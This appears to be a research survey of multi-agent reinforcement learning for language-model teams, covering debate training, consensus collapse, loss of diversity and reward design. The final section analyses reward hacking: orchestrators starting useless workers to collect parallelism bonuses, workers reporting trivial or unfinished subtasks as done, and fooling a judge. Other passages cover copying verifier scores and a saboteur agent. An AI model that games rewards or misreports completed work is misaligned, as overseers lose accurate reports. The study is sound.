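In turn 2, training made helpful changes more common and harmful ones much rarer, so these agents became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result was weaker on ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, where helpful changes in turn 2 rose from 7.6% to 12.7% but harmful ones also rose, from 7.2% to 8.6%.

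However, from the second turn on, the agents' prompts included the verifier's score for every answer and a note that the scores were generally quite reliable. An agent could therefore do well by copying the highest-scoring answer, without judging anyone's reasoning. This could also explain why the skill carried over to new tasks. Agents trained on ANLI reached 72.0% on GSM8K after three turns, compared with 64.0% for untrained agents. Park and colleagues don't compare their teams with the obvious alternative of taking the highest-scoring first-turn answer and skipping the discussion.

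The bonus for breaking with a wrong majority had almost no effect. Agents did so in 12.4% of cases, the same as without the bonus, and they gave up right answers to a wrong majority just as often, in 5.6% of cases. Rewarding agents for siding with a right majority worked better, cutting the rate at which they abandoned a right answer that most of the others shared from 5.3% to 2.7%. The bonus for persuading others when right made little difference.

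Unlike most studies, this one tracked harmful changes of answer, but it did not track how often a whole team finished on the same wrong answer.

### Does the partner have to learn too?

Park and colleagues also argue that agents must train together, because an agent that trains with a fixed partner won't learn to collaborate. Their evidence comes from a mathematical game rather than language models. In each turn, two players either collaborate or act alone. Acting alone brings a higher reward at first, but once the players have collaborated enough, both receive the maximum reward of 1 in every later turn.

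In the two-turn version, let s be the reward for acting alone and c the smaller reward for collaborating. If a fixed partner collaborates with probability π, the best response is to collaborate when

(1 − s) · π ≥ s − c

For example, if s is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the partner has to collaborate at least 60% of the time. Two players who learn together collaborate, according to the proof, when

1 > 3s − 2c

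This is almost the same as the fixed-partner condition with π set to one half. So in the short game, learning together is no better than learning with a partner that collaborates half the time, and a partner that collaborates 70% of the time would teach more collaboration. Learning together had a clear advantage only in games of 10 and 20 turns, where players that adapted to each other collaborated far more than players with a fixed partner, even one that collaborated 70% of the time.

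The researchers compared joint training of language models with no training and with imitation of successful debates. Imitation lowered accuracy by 11 points in both the second and third turns. The researchers didn't train one agent while freezing its partners, so the claim that joint training is necessary is untested for real debates.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against it. Its method, SDRL, trains a single model with no partner. The model answers a question eight times, and each answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The researchers discard questions on which all eight answers earn the same reward. They then show the model two of its answers, one as its own previous answer and the other as a different agent's. They prompt it to find where the two conflict, work out which steps are wrong, and change its answer only if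 the other agent is right. The model writes several replies, which earn rewards by the same rule, and training uses both the first answers and the replies.

In the more successful version, the two answers are the most common one and the runner-up, in random order. If the most common answer is wrong and the runner-up is right, the model earns the reward only by choosing the less common answer, whereas a reward for matching the majority would teach it to choose the wrong one.

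The table compares SDRL with ordinary training that used the same mathematics problems and the same optimizer. Five copies of the trained model answered each question, voted, debated for one round and voted again. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Model | Training | First vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 34.1 | 35.8 |
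| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | SDRL | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SDRL | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Debate added almost nothing for the models with ordinary training, but it added 3.5 and 4.9 points for the two larger SDRL models. The scores are averages over five runs, but three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. SDRL takes more computation per step because the model writes extra replies. To check whether this explained the gain, Liu and colleagues stopped training the 4-billion-parameter model after 125 steps instead of 200, which used less computation than the ordinary training. It still scored 55.8 after debate, compared with 52.9 for the model with ordinary training.

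As with MAPoRL, the agents corrected more wrong answers and abandoned fewer right ones. In debates with the 4-billion-parameter model, corrections rose from 5.3% to 9.4% of answers, and changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. These agents had no verifier scores to follow, so the result is better evidence that they learned to judge the answers themselves. The effect was much smaller outside mathematics. Across four sets of multiple-choice and preference questions, debate lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with ordinary training and raised it by 0.2 points with SDRL.

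The training doesn't prevent wrong answers from spreading. On MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, debate still lowered the 4-billion-parameter team's score from 87.0 to 85.9. In one example, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. One agent answered 2, the coefficient of k, and other agents adopted this answer over the next two rounds. The wrong responses were about three times as long as the right ones at the start, and the researchers suspect their length let them dominate what the agents read. Like Park and colleagues, the researchers counted harmful changes of answer but not unanimous mistakes.

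### Can a reward for early agreement prevent collapse?

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, take almost the opposite approach. They use "debate collapse" broadly, for debates that end in a wrong decision and for those in which the agents never settle their differences. In untrained teams of five different models, they found that failed debates involved more changes of mind, more disagreement and a less decisive final vote. They then trained the agents jointly to reduce all three. Their method, UDPO, adds up four rewards:

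- Stability is highest when agents never change their answers.
- Agreement is highest when all pairs of agents agree in every round, starting with the answers they give before any discussion.
- Decisiveness is highest when the final vote is unanimous and no single agent's absence would change it.
- Correctness is 1 if the majority's final answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

A team that is unanimously wrong from the start gets full marks on the first three. Whether that makes it a high-scoring team depends on the weights. The table applies the published formulas to five agents that debate for five rounds. It first gives all four rewards a weight of 1, then reduces the first three to a third each, so that together they count as much as correctness. (In the split votes, a tie after removing one agent counts as no change.)

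| What happens | All weights 1 | First three weights ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| Two right agents persuade the other three in the first round | 3.75 | 1.92 |
| All five make the same mistake from the start | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Three wrong agents persuade the two right ones in the first round | 2.80 | 0.93 |
| Three right agents outvote two wrong ones, and nobody changes | 2.74 | 1.58 |
| Three wrong agents outvote two right ones, and nobody changes | 1.74 | 0.58 |

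With equal weights, a unanimous mistake scores higher than a right answer that wins by three votes to two. The smaller weights correct this. But with either set of weights, two right agents that can't persuade the others raise the team's reward by giving in, so in that case the reward favors consensus collapse over honest disagreement.

In UDPO, only the correctness reward discourages a confident wrong consensus, and the method weakens that reward for the agents that seem to need it most. For agents that were more uncertain in a trial run, UDPO puts more weight on stability, agreement and decisiveness, and less on correctness. At the default setting, if an agent has an uncertainty of 0.4 on every measure, UDPO multiplies the first three weights by 1.6 and divides the correctness weight by 1.6.

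Whether training discourages a unanimous mistake also depends on the baseline. With GRPO, a mistake shared by every attempt at a question would have an advantage of zero, but UDPO compares each debate with the average over a batch of different questions. Going by the scores that Tang and colleagues report for untrained teams of three on GSM8K, the average reward with equal weights would start at roughly 2.6. A unanimous mistake would earn 3.0, so training would reinforce it. With the smaller weights, the average would be about 1.2 and the mistake would earn 1.0, so training would discourage it.

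Training with UDPO raised the five-agent team's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.4% to 92.3%. Two other joint training methods, MAPPO and RMAAC, reached 73.6% and 75.8%. On questions about common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, the UDPO team scored about 16 or 17 points higher than the untrained team. These gains indicate that the teams didn't simply learn to agree on wrong answers, whatever the reward favors in principle.

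But the comparison doesn't show that rewarding agreement caused the improvement. The researchers set up MAPPO to optimize for consensus, and they never trained a team with UDPO on correctness alone. Removing only the agreement reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 92.3% to 88.2%, which is some evidence that it helped.

The method may also work because it addresses a different failure, split votes rather than wrong consensus. Indecision in the final vote, measured from 0 for a unanimous team to at most 1, averaged 0.67 in the failed debates on GSM8K, so at most about a third of those failures can have been unanimous. Most were split votes, and training agents to resolve their differences could well help with those. But a team that agrees on a wrong answer scores 0, the same as one that agrees on the right answer. Tang and colleagues report accuracy and average disagreement after training,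 but not how often the trained teams were unanimously wrong, so we can't tell from the experiment whether wrong consensus became more or less common.

They also tested the teams with a saboteur, an agent that deliberately introduced subtle errors. With one saboteur among the five agents, accuracy on GSM8K fell nearly as much with UDPO (12.7 points) as without training (13.5 points), though the trained team stayed well ahead. A separate test on Qwen agents was much more favorable to UDPO, with accuracy falling by 5.2 points with it and 34.6 points without training. However, the starting accuracies those figures imply don't match the ones reported for all-Qwen teams elsewhere in the paper.

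### Rewarding the fact that changes minds

An agent's dissent is most useful when it knows something the others don't. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained agents for this situation with a method called CoSIR. One model plays every agent in a team of two to four, and the team must choose the best of four options. Each option has ratings of −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings.

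In 45% of the games, the ratings everyone can see favor a wrong option. For instance, everyone may know of one good rating for option B, while two agents each know of a different good rating for option A. The team would agree on B without those two ratings, and A and B would be tied with only one of them.

Because the table is simple, a program can calculate the probability that each option is best, given what an agent has seen and heard. CoSIR uses these probabilities to reward three kinds of behavior.

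An agent earns a reward for sharing information according to how much it helps the listeners. If a rating raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for one listener, it is worth log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Doing so for two listeners is worth 2 bits, before a discount for messages that listeners might miss. An agent that repeats what everyone knows earns nothing and receives a small deduction. An agent that invents a rating receives a penalty, even if the rating happens to point to the right option.

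Requesting earns a reward based on how much a truthful reply would help, whether or not a reply ever comes.

When an agent privately chooses an option, it earns a reward for using information. The reward is the probability of that option given the agent's evidence, plus a term for adding up the ratings correctly. An agent that chooses B before it hears about A's good ratings can still score well, because B was the best choice on the evidence it had. It scores lower if it still chooses B after hearing about them.

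An agent with an important rating is therefore rewarded for speaking up even if the team ignores its message. Under the individual rewards that Jha and colleagues tested, an ignored message earned its sender nothing, and agents learned to keep quiet.

Chen and colleagues compared CoSIR with the untrained models and with models trained in the same game but rewarded only for the team's final outcome. They then tested the agents on seven new tasks. HiddenBench, where each agent holds a private clue, is the most similar to the training game. BenchForm is the most relevant to wrong consensus because it tests whether an agent answers correctly under peer influence. The scores are averages over four test runs.

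| Task and model | Untrained | Outcome reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B | 64.6 | 66.5 | 71.9 |
| HiddenBench, Gemma-3-4B | 33.9 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| BenchForm, Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| BenchForm, Qwen3-4B | 46.2 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| BenchForm, Gemma-3-4B | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Across all seven tasks, CoSIR scored about 3 to 4 points higher on average than training on the outcome alone. Its agents also revealed more of what they knew. On HiddenBench, the Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. The researchers measured task scores and behavior in conversation, but not how often teams agreed on a wrong answer.

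On BenchForm, the gains over the untrained models were only 0.6 to 3.3 points. TalkHier, which organizes the discussion into a hierarchy without changing the weights, did better there with all three models. One reason may be that CoSIR teaches agents to trust each other. The program that calculates the probabilities treats every reported rating as true unless the agent has seen the true one. A teammate that invents a rating is penalized, but a listener scores best by believing it, so an agent that rightly doubts the report and keeps its original choice can score lower than one that believes it.

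## Do agents trained together come to reason alike?

An agent can correct a teammate's mistake only if it hasn't made the same mistake itself. Suppose three agents each answer 70% of questions correctly and settle each question by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the vote adds nothing and the team scores 70%. In an intermediate case, the agents are all right or all wrong together on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest, which gives 74.2%.

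| Errors | Majority of three right | Majority of nine right | At least one of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| The same on half of the questions | 74.2% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Independent | 78.4% | 90.1% | 97.3% |

In the intermediate case, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however many agents vote. Three agents can also do better than they would if their errors were independent. If no two of them fail on the same question, which is possible because their error rates add up to only 90%, the majority is always right.

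*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also found diminishing returns from adding agents in real teams that vote or debate without joint training, although performance leveled off later in teams that mixed different models. Only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped.

Teammates can be too similar for three reasons. Copies of one model start out with the same habits, reinforcement learning narrows the range of what each model writes, and discussion makes agents more alike. All three can operate at once in joint training, so a fall in variety during training isn't enough to identify the cause.

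### Starting from the same model

*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent several days fine-tuning other models. Within the first hour, each had picked the same public collection of reasoning examples as its main source of training data, and none had compared it with an alternative. The collection made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets.

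After 36 hours, one agent noticed that every model the team had fine-tuned relied on that collection. The team tried a different line of models, but it scored about 55 when the team's best had reached about 62. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining the same model. The choice may have been good, but the agents made it without a test, so their agreement gave the team no more evidence for it than one agent's choice would have.

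Agents that share weights can still learn to do different things. In Jha and colleagues' maze, they learned to search different branches, and Zarov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents with shared weights and a team reward learned to divide the work in a game of hide-and-seek. But agents that divide the work may still make the same mistakes, such as misreading a clue in the same way while searching different branches.

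### How reinforcement learning narrows a model

The evidence on this cause comes mostly from single models. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared a model's answers during reinforcement learning with the same number of answers from the model before that training. The model in training solved new questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. It also tried fewer different answers, even on questions it had never answered correctly.

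That is surprising, because with GRPO a model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. Song and colleagues conclude that when the model learns to concentrate on a few answers to questions it has solved, this makes it do the same on questions it hasn't.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves in a simplified setting that training favors correct solutions that were already common. For example, if a model solves a problem by a common method 40% of the time and by a rare one 10% of the time, training makes each correct method that has come up in training four times as likely relative to everything else.

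| | Before training | After, if training saw both methods | After, if training saw only the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | 40% | 64% | 72.7% |
| Rare method | 10% | 16% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 20% | 22.7% |

In eight attempts, the model has a 43% chance of never using the rare method but less than a 2% chance of never using the common one, so the rare method is much more likely to become even rarer. Gai and colleagues also attribute the loss of variety to the common method's larger gain when both appear in the training samples, 24 points against 6. But in this setting, those gains leave the ratio at four to one, so the variety among correct solutions doesn't change.

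Both papers measured how much samples from one model varied. If every agent in a team runs on that model, their answers should become more alike too, but neither paper tested this.

### More alike and more accurate

One study did track similarity in a jointly trained team. In *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to answer questions using Wikipedia. A rewriter turns the question into search queries, a reranker picks the useful documents, and an answerer writes the answer. All three ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and shared a reward for the final answer, with separate penalties for badly formed output.

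For each of the three roles, the researchers compared outputs from different attempts at the same question. The outputs became more similar during training in every role, while the team got better at the task. The best version raised the team's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, from 21.5 to 50.9 out of 100 on the test questions.

The agents had mostly settled on habits that worked. The rewriter wrote two queries, the reranker picked two or three documents, and the answers became short. Penalties encouraged some of this, since the rewriter lost reward if it wrote more than four queries and the answerer lost reward if it wrote too much. When the researchers removed the penalties from one version, the rewriter wrote about six queries per question and the F1 score fell from 49.5 to 44.0.

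Greater similarity within a role is therefore not a failure in itself. This team uses one set of queries and one answer, so it gains nothing from variation between a rewriter's possible attempts, whereas a team that votes depends on such variation. Chen and colleagues caution that their data can't rule out a harmful loss of variety later or on other tasks. They compared attempts within each role, not teammates with one another, so the result doesn't show whether the rewriter, reranker and answerer came to share blind spots.

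### What discussion adds

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much variety of opinion discussion removes in untrained teams. They gave 25 copies of a small model different occupations and opinions, and had them discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. To see how much variety the agents would have lost without discussion, they also did a matching solo run in which each agent saw only its own earlier replies. A separate model rated each reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the researchers used the variance of these ratings to measure how far apart the agents' opinions were.

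| Who each agent could read | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| About six others, mostly neighbors on a ring | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| About seven others, mostly in its own half of the group | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| All 24 others | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

The groups ended less varied than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. Averaged over the three networks, the groups lost 0.46 of variance and the solo agents lost 0.25, so more than half of the groups' loss would have happened without any discussion.

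The solo agents' variance fell to 0.315 in the second round and then hardly changed. Only the first-round prompts specified how strongly agents should word their opinions, so this drop may partly reflect the change in instructions.

Discussion also pushed the groups towards an extreme rather than a compromise. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. But these questions have no right answer, and the ratings measured opinions rather than reasoning, so the results can't show how much accuracy a team would lose.

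Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the prompts. The most effective hid the agents' names, merged near-identical arguments, and had each agent answer twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. An agent changed its opinion only if both answers moved it in the same direction. This doubled the final variance from 0.113 to 0.226. Like the other two changes, though, it mostly delayed the loss of variance, by about one round.

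Even this loss may occur without teammates. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three untrained agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic or task. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from its starting point. One model talking to itself showed a similar pattern.

Kong and colleagues also show that two measures of variety can give opposite results. When they raised the randomness of one model's word choice from zero to a very high setting, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance in meaning between its early and later text fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Teams of different models didn't reliably do better, though a conversation with no goal is weak evidence of how a team would solve problems.

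### Training each copy on its own answers

One remedy is to let copies of a model diverge. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts with six copies of a model, three as generators and three as critics. The generators answer a question separately, the critics revise the answers after reading summaries of the others, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

Each generator then trains only on its own answers that match the final vote. Each critic trains on its debates that ended with the winning answer, including some that started with a different one. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the agents learn from episodes they worked on together.

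Over five rounds of this training, a Phi-3 team's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0%, and a Mistral team's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single fine-tuned model, used for every agent, stopped improving after one round and then got worse.

Subramaniam and colleagues measured variety between teammates by how improbable one critic's replies were under another critic's weights, and by how much the replies differed in meaning. Variety rose on one measure and held steady on the other, but fell sharply with the single fine-tuned model.

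It is less clear whether that variety caused the better scores. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems after one round of training, with standard errors of about 2 points.

| Base model | One fine-tuned model for every agent | Separate generators, no trained critics | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
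| Llama-3 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

Without trained critics, the separate generators did no better than one model used throughout. Much of the first-round gain must therefore depend on training the critics, not just on having different generators. Variety and accuracy rose together over later rounds, but the extra training could have caused both.

The method also trains every agent that shares a popular mistake on that mistake. The agents could end up explaining the same wrong answer in different ways, and these measures of variety would not detect the problem.

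Training and running several copies of a model takes a lot of hardware and time. The experiments with open models used four large GPUs and between 120 and 240 gigabytes of memory, and testing took 12 to 24 hours. Ben-Gal's and Tong's teams avoided much of this by giving each agent a small set of trainable weights on top of a shared model.

### Rewarding variety

Another option is to reward agents for being different. With GRPO, developers can't do this by giving the same bonus to every attempt at a question. If four attempts each gain 0.2, their average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore rewards each attempt for its average distance from the others. (In a team, a bonus for differences between members wouldn't cancel, as long as training compares several team attempts and some are more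 varied than others.)

Even a small bonus for an unusual method can have a large effect. Suppose four attempts are all correct, three by the same method and one by another, and the unusual one earns a slightly higher reward. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the unusual attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, however small the bonus was. The same happens if all four are wrong, so training would then strongly encourage an unusual mistake.

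Gai and colleagues avoid this by rewarding rarity only in correct solutions. Encouraging variety in all answers helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500. Song and colleagues tested two methods. One rewards answers the model has seldom given before, except when every attempt is correct. The other penalizes answers the model repeats within a batch. Over three runs, both did better than ordinary GRPO on nearly all their tests. These experiments, too, measured variety within a single model. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) also uses a single model, rewarding both accuracy and variety when it reasons from several points of view.

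A model can also earn a reward for variety without becoming more useful. When Kong and colleagues trained models to produce more varied text, separate conversations became less alike, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe ParaManager, an orchestrator that can call agents and tools in parallel. It earns half of its diversity reward for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round, and half for using at least three different tools. Neither half depends on whether the agents reason differently. The workers' weights stay fixed, so this isn't joint training.

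The total reward is the sum of scores for correctness, formatting, diversity and efficiency, each worth up to 1. An efficient, well-formatted attempt earns 3 if it gives the right answer but misses both diversity targets, and also if it gives a wrong answer but meets both.

Before training, ParaManager sent most work to one of its three models. Afterwards, it split the work almost evenly, at 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%, although the diversity reward counted tools rather than models. It averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks with all three models and 65.5% with only Qwen3-30B. But the larger pool included GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 3 points higher than Qwen3-30B when each was used alone with majority voting, so the gain may partly come from access to a better model. Yuan and colleagues didn't include an orchestrator trained without the diversity reward in their main comparisons, and they didn't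 measure how much the workers' reasoning varied.

### Training different models together

Even a team built from different models, rather than copies of one, will make correlated errors. Fadel and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which models gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greatest among the more accurate models.

Different models can learn from each other's answers while keeping their own weights. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have each model answer the same questions separately, then train every model on all the answers. Their method, HACPO, adjusts each model's baseline to its ability and counts answers from stronger partners more heavily. The models never exchange messages, and each works alone after training.

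The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Each model that trained alone generated twice as many answers as each model that shared.

| Model | Training partner | Trained alone | Simple sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
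| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.4 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

HACPO beat separate training by 3.6 points on average, while sharing without HACPO's adjustments did worse than separate training every time. In a test with three models from different families, the gains were 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 points. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares other methods, such as sharing only the scores or only a partner's verified successes.

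The stronger models in these pairs probably learned something from the weaker ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher success rate than its larger partner on 627 of 7,424 problems, although some of these differences may be luck. However, HACPO gives less weight to a partner's answer when the model learning from it assigns that answer a low probability. This keeps training stable, but it also discounts the unfamiliar reasoning a different model could contribute.

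Zhang and colleagues report accuracy in their main results, but not whether the models became more alike. For a team that votes, greater similarity could matter as much as the gain in accuracy. Suppose three agents with independent errors each improve by 3.6 points, from 70% to 73.6%, but on half of the questions they are now either all right or all wrong. Their majority vote would then be right 78.2% of the time, down slightly from 78.4%.

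## How do teams raise their score without doing the task better?

ParaManager, the orchestrator that Yuan and colleagues trained, gets part of its reward for calling several tools, whether or not the tools help. Signs of teamwork, such as the number of agents started, messages sent or tools called, are easy to count, but an agent can usually produce them with less effort than the useful work they are supposed to indicate. Developers reward them anyway because an orchestrator rewarded only for the final result may never learn to use its workers.

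### The three parts of Kimi K2.5's reward

Moonshot's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the best-known example. Its orchestrator earns

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the final solution, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting workers, r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the workers complete, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. (Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speedup. Moonshot's own formula labels it an "instantiation reward", which is easier to earn.)

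Moonshot doesn't give the weights or say exactly how it counts workers. Suppose the orchestrator can start up to ten workers, r_parallel is the fraction of those ten it starts, r_finish is the fraction of subtasks completed, and both weights are 0.3.

| What the orchestrator does | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Splits the task between two useful workers | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.36 |
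| Starts ten workers on impossible subtasks, then solves the task alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Starts the same ten workers and gets the task wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Starts ten workers that only have to reply "done", then solves the task alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |

With r_parallel alone, ten useless workers score five times as much as two useful ones, whether or not the final answer is right. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism" and says that r_finish is meant to prevent it. In the example, r_finish puts the two useful workers ahead of the ten with impossible subtasks. But it also makes assigning trivial subtasks the best strategy, unless whatever judges completion can recognize that a reply of "done" doesn't show any work was done.

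### Why pay for workers at all?

The opposite failure is an orchestrator that does everything itself, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "serial collapse". The announcement on Kimi's website describes it as common and attributes it to delayed, sparse and changeable feedback from the workers.

Suppose an orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time when it works alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it still writes poor instructions. With practice, it would succeed 70% of the time by delegating. Training that rewards only the result makes it delegate less from the start, so it never gets that practice. The weaker soccer player in the lazy-agent example stopped shooting for the same reason.

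A bonus of 0.15 for delegating changes this. The average reward is now 0.55 for delegating and 0.50 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and improves. Once delegation succeeds 70% of the time, the orchestrator no longer needs the bonus. By then the bonus also does harm, because it still adds 0.15 for starting workers on tasks where they make no difference. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the task result is rewarded.

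Zhang points out that nobody has a theory of how fast to fade the bonus. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the bonus fades too early, or may have learned to start workers it doesn't need if the bonus fades too late. r_perf gives it no reason to stop starting them. With both weights at zero, every correct attempt in the table scores 1.

Moonshot also encouraged delegation by writing training prompts that call for searching many sources at once or following several lines of reasoning, which one agent would struggle to finish within its budget of steps. The prompts contain no instruction to delegate. Using such tasks is safer than giving a bonus for delegation, because useless workers don't help to finish the task.

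### Counting only the slowest worker

The budget itself also discourages fake teamwork. *Kimi K2.5* divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of workers that run at the same time. The length of the attempt is its number of critical steps,

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

The table applies this to a job that needs 60 steps of searching.

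| Plan | All steps | Critical steps | All steps ÷ critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Three workers take 20 steps each | 61 | 21 | 2.9 |
| Three workers take 50, 5 and 5 steps | 61 | 51 | 1.2 |
| Three workers take 20 steps each, and seven more repeat 10 of them each | 131 | 21 | 6.2 |

A limit on critical steps favors an even split. The seven extra workers don't help the team, but they don't count against the limit as long as they finish before the slowest useful worker. The ratio in the last column is more dangerous as a target. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to measure speedup and warn that redundant workers can inflate it. Here it more than doubles, although the team finishes no sooner.

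*Kimi K2.5* reports that the trained swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on wide searches, and that its F1 score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show that the whole system worked, but not which parts of the reward it needed. The description of the method names both failures but does not include how often they occurred, and Zhang notes that Moonshot published too little detail for anyone to reproduce the training.

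### Why Moonshot froze the workers

*Kimi K2.5* trained only the orchestrator. The workers ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, small ones at first and larger ones later, and training treated their reports like any other tool output. The paper attributes this choice to two familiar problems, the difficulty of assigning credit and the risk of unstable training.

Freezing the workers also prevents them from learning to report unfinished subtasks as complete, as they could if they were trained on r_finish. The orchestrator can still learn to assign subtasks that are easy to complete.

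Wu and colleagues object that the two roles then can't adapt to each other. If developers later use the updated model for both roles, the orchestrator also has to work with workers unlike those it trained with. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains both roles together and gives no bonus for delegation, speed or short attempts. The team reward depends only on the final answer.

To decide how much of that reward reaches each worker, a judge reads the worker's report together with its assignment, its search results and the correct answer to the question. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. For a team advantage of +1 or −1, and before an adjustment for the number of workers, a worker receives:

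| Judge's label | Team did well | Team did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

This limits what a worker can gain by fooling the judge. If the judge rates a useless report as helpful, the worker escapes the penalty when the team does badly, but it never receives more than the team's advantage. The adjustment for the number of workers keeps updates from growing just because a team has more workers.

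On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than joint training with a plain team reward and used 24.5% fewer critical steps. A team can therefore become more efficient without a reward for efficiency. Moonshot's bonuses may still have been necessary, because Wu and colleagues started from a model whose supervised fine-tuning may have taught it to delegate before reinforcement learning began.

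### Looking for needless branches

*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded parallel work with a bonus throughout training and looked for signs that the model was exploiting it. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to split its reasoning on mathematics problems into branches that run at the same time without seeing each other. The model then continues from all of them. The branches resemble a team of workers that share weights, and every branch receives the same advantage.

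A correct answer earns 1 plus a speed bonus, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The bonus is

min(0.5 · (1 − longest path / all tokens), 0.2)

where the longest path is the number of tokens that the model has to write one after another. If the steps in the table of search plans were tokens, the even split would earn the full 0.20 and the uneven one 0.08. Adding seven redundant workers to the even split would earn nothing more, because of the cap. Without the cap, they would raise the bonus from 0.33 to 0.42.

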